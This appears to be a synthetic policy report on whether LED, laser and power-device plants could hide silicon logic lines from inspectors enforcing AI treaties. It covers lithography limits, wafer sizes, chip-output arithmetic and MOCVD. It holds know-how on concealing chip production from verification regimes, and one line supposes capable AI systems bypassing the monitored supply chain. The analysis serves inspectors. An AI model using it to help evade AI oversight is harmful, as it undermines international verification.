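# LED, III-V and wide-bandgap power device plants as cover for silicon logic production

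## How logic chips and compound semiconductor devices are made, and why a treaty would look for hidden plants

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs), the radio amplifiers in mobile phones, the lasers that send data down optical fibre and the high-voltage switches in electric cars are all semiconductor devices. The plants that make them look much like computer chip plants. Both have cleanrooms, buy purified gases and acids, and use machines that print and etch patterns on thin discs of crystal. These devices are usually made from a compound semiconductor (a crystal that combines two or more elements), such as gallium nitride (GaN), gallium arsenide (GaAs), indium phosphide (InP) or silicon carbide (SiC), whereas logic chips, the chips that compute, are made from silicon.

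The resemblance matters for treaties on artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised logic chips, and several draft treaties would restrain AI by counting those chips from the day they leave the factory. The count would miss any chips made in a plant that inspectors do not know about. A government might hide a logic chip line in a "cover plant", a declared factory for LEDs, lasers or power devices whose ordinary production would account for the building, supplies, tools and staff. Whether this would work depends on how much the two kinds of manufacturing have in common.

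### From wafer to logic chip

A wafer is a thin, round slice of crystal with a mirror polish. Chip makers process the whole disc at once and cut it into separate chips at the end, so a larger disc gives more chips for much the same labour. Advanced logic typically runs on silicon wafers 300 mm across. Part of the reason, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is that each wafer costs more to process at the more advanced nodes. (A node is the label, such as 28 nm or 5 nm, for a generation of logic manufacturing. Smaller labels mean denser chips.)

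The basic part of a logic chip is the transistor, an electrical switch. Two regions of silicon, the source and the drain, lie at either end of a short channel. An electrode called the gate sits over the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulating film. The right voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current flow, and removing the voltage stops it. Electrons carry the current in an n-type transistor, while "holes", places where an electron is missing, carry it in a p-type transistor, which responds to the opposite voltage. CMOS, the technology behind practically all logic chips, wires the two types together so that one blocks the current whenever the other lets it through. This wastes very little power except during switching, so a chip can hold billions of transistors without overheating.

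A fab, or fabrication plant, builds these transistors in place by going round the same few operations again and again.

Deposition lays a thin film on the wafer, which may be an insulator, a metal or more silicon. Lithography then marks where the film should stay. A machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the photoresist, over the wafer, and a scanner projects ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The class of scanner, from i-line at the coarse end to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) at the fine end, largely determines how small the pattern can be. A developer washes away part of the resist and leaves the rest as a stencil. Etching then uses a reactive gas or a liquid to remove the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare.

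In implantation, an accelerator fires ions of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into chosen areas of the silicon. These dopants make a region n-type or p-type. The ions also damage the crystal, and many stop in positions where they are electrically inactive. The fab therefore anneals the wafer by heating it to around 1,000 °C, often for about a second. This is long enough to repair the crystal and bring the dopants into its lattice, but too short for them to diffuse far. Anneals this hot must come before the copper wiring is added, because the wiring can't withstand much more than 400 °C.

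Polishing with a pad and a chemical slurry flattens the surface between layers. A scanner that prints very fine lines stays in focus over a depth of only about a tenth of a micrometre, so bumps from one layer would blur the next.

After making the transistors, the fab covers them with insulator, etches trenches and holes, fills these with copper and polishes off the excess. It repeats this about ten times or more, with different masks each time, to build the wiring that connects the transistors into circuits. According to IAPS, the whole process takes hundreds of steps and produces trillions of transistors on a single wafer. Machines carry the wafers and do nearly all the work, while engineers and technicians keep the tools running and look for defects. The patterned wafers then usually go to a different plant, which cuts, tests and packages the chips.

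### Five families of compound semiconductor plant

Compound semiconductor devices go through many of the same operations as logic chips, but in very different proportions. Their makers put much of the effort into the crystal. Before any patterning, they use epitaxy to grow layers of precisely chosen composition on the wafer, each continuing the crystal order of the one below. The main industrial method for III-V compounds, which combine elements from groups III and V of the periodic table (GaN, GaAs and InP, but not SiC), is metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD), which grows the layers from metal-bearing gases.

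LED plants make light sources for lamps, screens and car headlights. Most grow GaN on sapphire wafers, commonly 100 or 150 mm across. GaAs plants make power amplifiers and switches for phones, along with small lasers for sensing, mostly on 150 mm wafers. InP plants make lasers and light detectors for fibre-optic links, including those inside data centres. InP wafers are the smallest among the five families, typically 50 to 100 mm, though plants are starting to use 150 mm.

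SiC plants make high-voltage diodes and switches for electric cars, chargers and solar inverters. They work mainly on 150 mm wafers and are moving to 200 mm. GaN power plants make switches for fast chargers and power supplies. They grow GaN on 150 or 200 mm silicon wafers, with 300 mm on the way. SiC and GaN are both wide-bandgap materials, which withstand stronger electric fields than silicon.

The table compares mainstream products from these plants with two generations of logic. The figures are round numbers, and particular designs differ from them by a factor of two or so. A micrometre (µm) is 1,000 nm.

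| Product | Usual wafer | Masks | Finest pattern | Vertical structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 5 nm node | silicon, 300 mm | about 80 | lines about 15 nm wide | transistors in the top 0.1 µm; about 15 wiring layers |
| Logic, 28 nm node | silicon, 300 mm | 40 to 50 | gates about 30 nm long | transistors in the top 0.1 µm; about 10 wiring layers |
| LED | sapphire, 100 to 150 mm | about 5 | several µm | epitaxial stack of 5 to 10 µm; one or two metal layers |
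| GaAs radio chip | GaAs, 150 mm | 10 to 20 | 0.15 to 2 µm | epitaxial stack of a few µm; two or three metal layers |
| InP laser | InP, 50 to 100 mm | about 10 | grating lines of 0.1 µm, the rest 1 to 2 µm | epitaxial stack of a few µm, often from several rounds of growth |
| SiC switch | SiC, 150 mm, some 200 mm | about 10 | 0.5 to 1 µm | epitaxial layer near 10 µm; current runs down through the wafer |
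| GaN power switch | silicon, 150 to 200 mm | 10 to 20 | 0.3 to 1 µm | epitaxial stack of several µm; current runs sideways |

The mask column matters most. An LED wafer goes through lithography about five times, and a 5 nm logic wafer about eighty. Some compound devices do contain fine features. The grating that fixes a laser's colour has lines of about 100 nm, and some radio chips have gates not much larger. But these features occur in one layer of an otherwise coarse device, whereas a logic fab has to print dozens of fine layers and align each with the last to within a few nanometres. An inspector who finds deposition, etching and implantation tools in a SiC plant therefore learns very little, since any such plant needs them. The inspector would learn much more from how finely the tools can work and how many wafers they can handle.

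### What treaty drafts would have inspectors do

Authors who work on verification tend to prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the full argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI, if built under present conditions, to kill everyone. They reason that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, but that new cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 plants, which are comparatively easy to monitor. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report gives the same advice.

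This choice makes the treaty depend heavily on controlling chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if every new chip enters the control regime, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. A secret production line would keep adding unregistered chips, so one search would no longer be enough. Even a small number of these chips could matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips designed by the US company Nvidia, to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

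Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made early proposals for monitoring chip factories in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They list satellite images, which might show undeclared chip making visually or by its heat, customs records on hardware and raw materials, and visits to the plants. They think visitors could tell what kind of chips a plant can make from the presence of an EUV machine, and estimate its maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart went further, proposing a register of key production facilities, custody records that follow components along the supply chain, cameras, interviews with employees and stock audits. They thought inspections of fabs could start in under a year.

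Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are a little more guarded in a later MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They see no technological hurdles to monitoring new fab construction, but they think that inspecting fabs and controlling equipment and materials would take significant effort to implement.

The 2025 draft agreement puts these ideas into treaty text. Under Article VI, a technical body would track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation, and production would stop at any plant where this tracking proved unworkable. Members could not transfer AI chip-making equipment, even to one another, without the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Transfers to countries outside the agreement would be refused by default.

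Other work is less consistent in its coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found some form of chip production tracking in six, fab inspections in three and export controls on fab equipment in two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, is mainly about the use of large AI clusters and ruling out hidden ones. It discusses the search for chip plants as groundwork for one of its technical measures, chips that will not run forbidden workloads. Baker and colleagues expect most of that search to rely on satellite images and non-technical methods. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence make up three of their six layers of verification.

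### How hard a covert supply chain would be

Scher and Thiergart judge that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", so international rules and whistleblower programmes might be enough to catch an attempt. They give three reasons. The first is that few plants exist, and the second is that the leading nodes are out of reach in practice without EUV machines, which a verifier could track. The third is that they count hundreds to thousands of experts with the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, few enough for an agreement to monitor.

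The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from versions of its 5 nm node, which probably runs in only two or three plants. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the logic in an AI chip. Scher and colleagues write that this supply chain would be "hard to clandestinely replicate". Koopmanschap and Barten agree that, for now, a frontier fab is too complex and too big to build in secret.

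These are good reasons, but they apply mostly to leading-edge chips. The 2025 draft sets its threshold for "advanced computer chips" at 28 nm, and a fab can make 28 nm chips without a single EUV machine. Far more plants and people have worked at that node than at 5 nm. Scher and colleagues also admit an exception in China, whose emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. As algorithms improve, a given level of AI capability takes less computing power, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as the relevant threshold falls. Scher and Thiergart also worry that very capable AI systems could find new ways to make advanced chips that bypass the monitored supply chain.

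### Plants that declare another product

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in their eight proposals into 34 kinds, none of which covers factories that declare some other product. Two other sources come close to this subject. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could disguise a data centre as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant, and that it could get round fab inspections by concealing manufacturing capability, but they do not connect the two ideas. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes undeclared machines or secret rooms at declared chip fabs from undeclared fabs. For the first, he suggests checking the building's layout, purchases and everything that passes the gate. For the second, he suggests satellites and other intelligence, supplier records and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to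 a suspicious site.

A cover plant is on record as a building, so satellite images of its construction arouse no suspicion, but it is not listed as a chip fab and so is not subject to layout checks or gate monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert fab to remain larger and easier to detect than a covert data centre. That is reasonable for a building with no apparent purpose, but size is less revealing when a large cleanroom has a plausible owner and real customers.

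The 2025 draft also defines AI chip manufacturing equipment by use, as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and leaves the full list to an annex. Equipment for other advanced chips could move freely between members. Until the annex exists, the treatment of an etching tool or a mid-range scanner might depend on what the buyer says it is for. Monitoring of a fab that converts to another product would end once the technical body had overseen the conversion to its satisfaction. This would include a former logic fab that now makes power devices. Neither provision is unreasonable, since both are meant to keep the burden on other industries small, but they leave someone else to decide which non-logic plants to inspect.

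Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Later agreements, the Additional Protocols, extended declaration and inspection to certain non-nuclear sites, such as neighbouring facilities, but inspectors still had to work out where to look. Baker counts four countries in which the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services. In the fourth, Iraq, defeat in the Gulf War had given inspectors exceptional powers. Almost all of this record predates the Additional Protocols in the countries concerned, so it may understate what inspectors can now find on their own. Even so, a chip inspectorate with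 a long list of LED, laser and power-device plants could not search them all closely. Without a tip, it would have to choose by what each plant is physically able to make.

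## What a cover plant must explain, and what the hidden line must be able to make

An inspector choosing plants by what they can physically make needs to know how a cover would work, and needs a standard for which chips on the hidden line would matter. A factory that could secretly make only washing machine controllers would not threaten an AI treaty.

### Separate lines and shared lines

A hidden logic line can sit inside a cover plant in two ways.

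A separate line has its own cleanroom and tools. The declared factory makes LEDs or power switches in one hall, and a second hall, left off the plans given to inspectors, makes logic wafers. The two halls need not share anything, but the declared factory must account for everything an outsider can observe: the size of the building, its electricity and water use, the gas deliveries, the crates from toolmakers, and the number of people who arrive for each shift. This cover works against satellites, customs records and supplier lists, but fails once someone enters the hidden hall.

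On a shared line, declared devices and hidden logic wafers pass through some of the same tools. An inspector could tour the whole plant and see only tools on the declared list, so the evidence would lie in process records, the stock of photomasks, half-finished wafers and the tools' capabilities. But sharing requires far more overlap between the two processes than a separate hidden line would. A scanner bought for power switches must be able to print logic patterns, and the shared tools must be able to hold the wafer size used for logic. Gallium and other stray metals from the declared product must also not reach the silicon transistors in amounts that spoil them.

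A finding can therefore rule out a shared line but not a separate one, or the reverse. If every tool in a laser factory takes only 100 mm wafers, the factory can't run a useful shared line, but a closed hall could still hold a separate one. If inspectors have seen every room of a power-device plant, the plant can't have a separate line, but it might still run logic on its declared tools between visits. A plant could also combine the two, processing logic wafers in its declared furnaces and implanters but using separate scanners for them. In that case, inspectors should look for the scanners.

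### Conversion in the open

Cover differs from conversion, where an owner openly turns a plant to a new product. Chip plants often change hands and purposes. In June 2025 the US chip maker SkyWater bought Fab 25, a 200 mm silicon fab in Austin, Texas, from the German firm Infineon. SkyWater (2025) published the price ($73 million at closing, plus about $20 million for working capital), the capacity (about 400,000 wafer starts a year) and the plan to turn a fab that had served one owner into a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. About 1,000 employees transferred with the fab. Thirteen months later SkyWater itself became a subsidiary of IonQ, a quantum computing company (Petersen 2026, *IonQ Acquires SkyWater Technology*).

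Fab 25 is an example of an open change of use, though it was never a compound semiconductor plant. Anyone could follow the change through press releases, because a foundry needs customers to know it exists. A treaty body could simply require notice of such changes and then monitor the plant as a logic fab.

Open conversion is also a worry. The notes to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend tighter rules for chip-making equipment than for chips, partly because a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. A power-device plant full of scanners good enough for logic would give that country a head start without any deceit. This worry depends only on what the tools can do, while a suspicion of cover needs something more, such as rooms or records that the plant's declared business doesn't explain.

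### The argument in five premises

The case for treating compound semiconductor plants as likely cover runs as follows.

1. A hidden logic line needs things that attract notice: a large cleanroom, a heavy power supply, unusual tools and skilled people.
2. A compound semiconductor plant would account for the tools, because it uses the same ones or could plausibly order them.
3. Logic wafers processed in such a plant would stay clean enough to give working chips.
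4. The plant's staff could do the work, or the people who could do it would not look out of place there.
5. No easier cover exists.

If all five premises hold for a type of plant, it belongs near the top of an inspection list. If one fails, the type moves down, but how far depends on the form of cover. Contamination from the declared product is a serious problem for a shared line but a small one for a separate line behind its own air filters. The form of cover also changes what Premise 2 requires. The buyer needs a believable reason to order a tool for a separate line, whereas a tool on a shared line must be physically able to do both jobs.

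Premise 1 looks strongest at the leading edge. A modern fab takes about three years, $10 billion and 6,000 construction workers to build, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). Those figures describe a fab that has to compete on price, and a government that wanted a few thousand chips could build something much smaller. But a process with hundreds of steps would still need at least one of every kind of tool, even if each stood idle most of the day. The premise is weaker for older nodes, because many more plants use the tools and more companies sell them.

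Premise 5 compares a GaN plant with an ordinary silicon fab as cover. Even if a GaN plant could hide a logic line, a government might prefer the silicon fab, making car chips, because far less would need hiding there.

This report tests each premise in turn, covering tools and wafer sizes for each family of plant, then cleanliness, staff and the rival cover. The results depend on which chip the hidden line must make, because a scanner that is good enough for a 250 nm controller may be useless for an AI chip.

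### What each class of scanner can print

Node names are a poor guide to what a scanner must do. They once gave the size of a feature on the chip, but Grunewald and Phenicie compare them now to 4G and 5G, because they no longer match any one length. The limit on a scanner comes from optics, in a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × wavelength / NA

ASML defines CD, the critical dimension, as the smallest feature the machine can print, usually the width of one line in a dense row of equal lines and spaces. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the width of the cone of light the lens can gather. The coefficient k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist, the mask and the angle at which light strikes it. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

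I-line scanners, the coarsest class, use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* has an NA of 0.65, so its wavelength divided by its NA is 562 nm. ASML offers this machine at three resolutions: 350 nm as standard, 280 nm with ring-shaped illumination and 220 nm with a further option. These correspond to k1 values of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.39. Even a perfect process, with a k1 of 0.25, would reach only 140 nm, so this machine can't print a 28 nm chip's finest layers in a single exposure.

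A KrF scanner uses a krypton fluoride laser at 248 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N* has an NA of 0.80, so its ratio of wavelength to NA is 310 nm, and its rated resolution of 110 nm implies a k1 of 0.35. Dry ArF scanners use an argon fluoride laser at 193 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* has an NA of 0.93 and prints 65 nm, or 57 nm with polarised light, which lowers k1 to 0.27.

Immersion ArF machines keep the 193 nm laser and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a wider cone of light, so NA can exceed 1. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* has an NA of 1.35 and a finest resolution of 38 nm. Its k1 is again 0.27, and the limit for a single exposure is 36 nm, so almost no further improvement is possible without more exposures.

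EUV instead shortens the wavelength, to 13.5 nm. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that EUV optics have a lower NA than the best immersion lenses but still print smaller features because the wavelength is so much shorter. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nm at an NA of 0.33. The newest machines, at 0.55, reach 8 nm.

| Scanner class | Wavelength / NA | Rated resolution | k1 | Floor for one exposure | Finest logic node it usually serves | Wafers (ASML) |
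|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm / 0.65 | 220 nm | 0.39 | 140 nm | 350 to 250 nm | 200 and 300 mm |
| KrF | 248 nm / 0.80 | 110 nm | 0.35 | 78 nm | 130 nm | 200 and 300 mm |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm / 0.93 | 65 nm | 0.31 | 52 nm | 65 nm | 300 mm, some models also 200 mm |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm / 1.35 | 38 nm | 0.27 | 36 nm | 28 nm, or 7 nm with repeated exposures | 300 mm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm / 0.33 | 13 nm | 0.32 | 10 nm | 2 nm | 300 mm |

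The immersion row needs explaining because 7 nm logic has lines finer than one immersion exposure can print. Fabs get there by multiple patterning, printing every second line first and then the lines in between. ASML advertised an earlier immersion machine as printing down to 38 nm in one exposure and supporting 32 and 22 nm processes with double patterning. The Chinese foundry SMIC took the method much further. Grunewald and Phenicie record that its 7 nm process reached volume production in 2023, when export controls kept EUV machines out of China. An inspector can therefore count an immersion scanner as 7 nm equipment, whatever node its owner declares.

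Multiple patterning also depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. ASML quotes 20 nm for its i-line machine, 7.5 nm for KrF, 5 nm for dry ArF, and about 2.5 nm for matching immersion exposures to EUV ones. These figures are each measured slightly differently. A power switch with half-micrometre features can tolerate errors of tens of nanometres, so a power-device plant's order for a scanner with 5 nm overlay would be worth questioning.

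I-line and KrF scanners are much weaker evidence of hidden logic production. Advanced fabs use many of them, because only a few layers of a chip need the finest printing. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1060K* describes a KrF machine meant for the less demanding metal, contact and implant layers at nodes between 20 and 29 nm. A hidden logic line could therefore make heavy use of scanners that many compound semiconductor plants can order without arousing suspicion, but it would also need at least one machine that those plants have little reason to own.

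### The 200 mm ceiling

Wafer diameter also matters, because the finer machines don't come in a 200 mm version. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists i-line and KrF scanners for both 200 and 300 mm wafers. In 2016 ASML introduced a 200 mm version of its dry XT machines for automotive and industrial fabs that want to replace ageing equipment. Wherever ASML states a wafer size for an immersion scanner, it is 300 mm. The EUV machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* also exposes only 300 mm wafers.

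Dry ArF is the borderline class. The current XT:1460K is a 300 mm tool, but the older XT:1450G handled both 200 mm and 300 mm wafers at 65 nm, according to GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment*, a parts catalogue. The equipment list for SkyWater's 200 mm fab in Minnesota includes a 193 nm scanner that the company rates below 65 nm, yet the processes it sells on 200 mm wafers are 130 nm and 90 nm CMOS. Making chips at the scanner's finest node requires every other process step to support that node too.

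Fab 25 reaches a slightly finer node. SkyWater says it has 65 nm infrastructure, and I-Connect007 (2025) gives its range as 130 nm to 65 nm. 65 nm appears to be the finest logic node offered on 200 mm wafers anywhere.

This limit is more commercial than physical. Intel made its 45 nm processors with dry ArF scanners and double patterning on 300 mm wafers, so a determined engineering team could probably get a node or so further on a 200 mm line than the market offers. Going well below 45 nm would take an immersion scanner built or rebuilt for 200 mm wafers, a size its makers have moved on from, along with etching, deposition and inspection tools of the same generation. No 200 mm plant in ordinary production comes near the draft agreement's 28 nm threshold.

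Inspectors should be careful, though, about treating a plant's wafer size as fixed. ASML's i-line machine switches between 200 and 300 mm with less than a week of downtime, so a declaration that a plant runs 200 mm wafers describes only the current setting of such a tool. An immersion scanner, by contrast, has no 200 mm setting that would explain its presence in a cover plant.

### How many wafers an AI accelerator takes

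It remains possible that a government would accept old technology and make up for it in volume. Whether that works is a matter of arithmetic:

wafers per accelerator = transistor count / (density × wafer area × yield)

Density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, and yield is the share of chips that work. The H100 is a good unit because the draft agreement also counts in H100s. NVIDIA says it has 80 billion transistors, and TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists a chip area of 814 mm² and a density of 98 million transistors per mm².

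For older nodes, the fairest transistor densities come from graphics processors that Nvidia sold in earlier years. The 216 million per mm² that Grunewald and Phenicie quote for a TSMC 3 nm process is an estimate of what the process can fit, and whole chips usually fall below such figures. Nvidia's G80 of 2006, a 90 nm chip, has 681 million transistors on 484 mm², or 1.4 million per mm². HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100* gives 54 billion transistors for the A100, the H100's 7 nm predecessor. On 826 mm², that is 65 million per mm².

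Yield is harder to estimate. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported yields of 60 to 80 per cent for TSMC's first 3 nm wafers and 10 to 20 per cent for Samsung's. Assuming 60 per cent for every line limits the comparison to node and wafer size.

At 90 nm, a 200 mm wafer (31,416 mm²) holds 44 billion transistors, 26.4 billion of them in working chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so matching that count takes about three wafers. At 7 nm, a 300 mm wafer (70,686 mm²) holds 4.6 trillion transistors, 2.76 trillion of them in working chips. That is enough to match 34 H100s, at about 0.03 of a wafer each.

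The table adds two intermediate nodes, 65 nm (the most advanced that 200 mm plants offer) and 28 nm (the draft agreement's threshold). Their densities come from Nvidia's GT200 (1.4 billion transistors on 576 mm²) and GM200 (8 billion on 601 mm²).

| Hidden line | Density (million per mm²) | Wafers per H100's worth of transistors | H100's worth per month from 10,000 wafer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
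| 90 nm on 200 mm | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3,300 |
| 65 nm on 200 mm | 2.4 | 1.8 | 5,700 |
| 28 nm on 300 mm | 13.3 | 0.14 | 70,000 |
| 7 nm on 300 mm | 65 | 0.029 | 345,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 100. Density accounts for a factor of 46 and the larger wafer for another factor of 2.25.

In a year, the 7 nm line would make the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, more than twice the 1.5 to 2 million that IAPS estimates Nvidia shipped in 2024. The 90 nm line would make about 40,000, or 2 to 3 per cent of those shipments. In the best 200 mm case, if all of Fab 25's 33,000 wafer starts a month went to 65 nm AI chips, the plant would make as many transistors a month as about 19,000 H100s contain. A 7 nm line would need around 550 wafers a month to match that.

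These figures slightly overstate the hidden lines' output because they ignore the partial chips at a wafer's round edge, a loss of about a quarter for chips the size of the H100 and less for small ones. They also ignore the need to split large designs across several chips, a problem that grows quickly at old nodes. A scanner's exposure field is 26 by 33 mm, which limits a normal chip to 858 mm². At 7 nm the H100's design would need two chips side by side. At 90 nm it would cover 57,000 mm² of silicon and need at least 67 chips. Data would have to travel constantly between them, which takes longer and uses more energy than moving it within one chip.

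The H100 is no longer a large accelerator, either. Nvidia's Blackwell, which Epoch AI lists among the leading AI chips, has 208 billion transistors. Matching that count would take about eight 200 mm wafers at 90 nm, while one 300 mm wafer at 7 nm would hold enough transistors for 13 Blackwells. At 10,000 wafer starts a month, the 90 nm line would make the equivalent of about 1,300 Blackwells and the 7 nm line about 130,000.

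### Electricity

The biggest disadvantage of an old node is its energy use, which a transistor count leaves out. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that smaller transistors run faster and use less energy. A transistor's switching energy depends on its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch) and on the square of the voltage. SkyWater runs its 90 nm logic at 1.2 volts, whereas a modern AI chip runs at around 0.75 volts. The higher voltage alone multiplies the switching energy by about 2.5, and the larger transistors and longer wires increase it further.

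Old graphics cards give a rough estimate of total power. The card built around the G80 drew about 155 watts, and matching the H100's transistor count would take 117 of them, drawing 18 kilowatts together. That is about 26 times the H100's maximum of 700 watts. The same calculation gives about 13 kilowatts at 65 nm, 2.5 at 28 nm and 0.6 at 7 nm.

Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. If those were H100s, the chips would need 3.5 megawatts, no more than a modest factory. A cluster built from 90 nm parts with the same number of transistors would need 90 megawatts before cooling, and a full year's output of the 90 nm line would need over 700, as much as a large power station unit supplies. A secret 200 mm line would therefore shift much of the concealment problem from the chip plant to the data centre, which is easier to find with satellites and grid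 records.

A reasonable objection is that a secret 90 nm line could use modern chip designs instead of those from 2006, and better design accounts for most of the progress in AI chips. Grunewald and Phenicie cite Nvidia's estimate that, over a decade, smaller features made AI inference 2.5 times faster, while design changes, above all the move to numbers with fewer digits, made it 400 times faster. They also cite a more cautious estimate, for arithmetic at a fixed precision, of 4.9 times from smaller features and 7.2 times from design.

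The calculation already allows for that. It assumes the hidden line uses the H100's design and estimates only what the same number of transistors would cost on an older process. A chip built for only one kind of AI arithmetic might do the work with fewer transistors, perhaps several times fewer. That would narrow the gap, but a 7 nm line could use that simpler design too. Older transistors are also slower. The G80's arithmetic units ran at 1.35 GHz, while the H100 can run at nearly 2 GHz.

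### The line worth looking for

A 90 nm line is still a concern, because about 50 of its wafers would hold as many transistors as 16 H100s, the cluster size above which the draft agreement requires monitoring. But a state that wanted a strategically useful number of AI chips would have every reason to aim for 28 nm or finer, which requires 300 mm wafers and immersion scanners. A cover plant that can account for an immersion scanner is therefore far more serious than one that can account only for 200 mm tools up to dry ArF, since a line hidden by the latter would make few chips, and those would run hot and cost a lot to operate.

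Accelerators need more than logic chips. The H100 also needs five or six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests watching memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as the logic fabs. The operators of a hidden line would have to obtain memory, which helps inspectors, though least against a country that already makes its own or has a large stock.

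The number of scanners is a poor measure of the danger, because a 90 nm line and a 7 nm line with the same output need similar numbers. SkyWater's 90 nm process needs 28 to 38 mask steps, so 10,000 wafers a month require at most 380,000 exposures. Two KrF-class machines could do that at their rated speed, though a real plant would probably use three or four. A 7 nm process without EUV has about 80 masks, so the same output would need about five of ASML's latest immersion machines, at the 6,000 wafers a day ASML reports for them.

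A 7 nm line with a 60 per cent yield would need only about 100 wafers a month, not 10,000, to match the whole output of the large 90 nm line. A line that small would probably have a much lower yield, because engineers improve yield by learning from the wafers they process. At the 10 to 20 per cent reported for Samsung's first 3 nm wafers, it would need 300 to 600 wafers a month. Even 600 would occupy one immersion scanner for only about eight days a month. The other tools would be nearly as idle, and the cleanroom could be a small fraction of the size of a commercial fab's.

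## LED plants

An LED plant mostly grows crystal and does little patterning, so it can explain a large cleanroom, a large power supply and deliveries of dangerous gases, but few of the tools a logic line needs. The distinction is less clear for a handful of newer plants that make microscopic LEDs on 200 mm wafers. One of them, in Malaysia, is unusually well documented in public sources.

### How MOCVD grows the crystal

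An LED emits light when electrons and holes recombine in a thin layer of crystal. In a blue LED, that layer is indium gallium nitride about 3 nm thick, with GaN above and below it. Most white LEDs are blue LEDs coated with phosphor. MOCVD grows the whole stack in a single run.

A robot or an operator sets the wafers in shallow pockets on a wafer carrier, a graphite disc coated with silicon carbide, inside a sealed steel chamber. Heaters under the carrier bring it to about 1,050 °C. The gallium comes from trimethylgallium, a liquid that catches fire in air, so the plant keeps it in a sealed steel bottle. Hydrogen bubbles through the bottle, picks up the vapour and carries it to the chamber, which is why engineers call it the carrier gas. Ammonia supplies the nitrogen and enters through a separate inlet, so that the two don't react too early. Over the hot wafers they combine:

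Ga(CH₃)₃ + NH₃ → GaN + 3 CH₄

The GaN joins the crystal below, and a pump draws off the methane.

The reactor needs thousands of ammonia molecules for every molecule of trimethylgallium, because ammonia breaks apart slowly even at growth temperature and nitrogen tends to escape from the surface. Gallium therefore limits growth, and the growth rate is proportional to the trimethylgallium flow. The controller can set the thickness by timing the valves, since a flow that grows 3 µm an hour grows 50 nm a minute. Many reactors also check the thickness with a laser. Light reflected from the top and bottom of the film interferes, so the reflection brightens and dims as the film grows. Each full cycle means the film has thickened by the wavelength divided by twice the refractive index, which is about 130 nm for a 633 nm laser and an index of 2.4.

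For the light-emitting layers, the reactor cools to around 750 °C, switches the carrier gas to nitrogen and adds an indium compound. A 1 °C error at this step shifts the emitted wavelength by about 1 nm, enough to matter to a buyer who needs lamps of the same colour. In the planetary reactors of the German toolmaker AIXTRON, each wafer spins on its own small disc while the carrier turns, which evens out temperature differences.

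A run takes roughly five to eight hours, and a common AIXTRON reactor holds eight 150 mm wafers or five 200 mm ones, so large plants need many reactors. LEDinside's *A Closer Look at Osram Kulim Plant*, a photo essay on a factory that opened in 2017, gives a planned output of 20,000 six-inch (150 mm) wafers a week. At three runs a day, a reactor would process 168 of these wafers a week, so the plant would need about 120 reactors.

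Logic fabs also use epitaxy, but they grow silicon or silicon-germanium from gases such as silane and germane. The machine processes one 300 mm wafer at a time and adds a few tens of nanometres in minutes, mostly in the source and drain regions, where the added crystal squeezes or stretches the channel and speeds up the transistor. An MOCVD reactor is unsuitable for this because it is built for different wafers and gases. Its inner surfaces are also coated with GaN, and gallium acts as a dopant in silicon. A team could strip and rebuild one, but the result would be worse than the silicon epitaxy machines that several companies sell.

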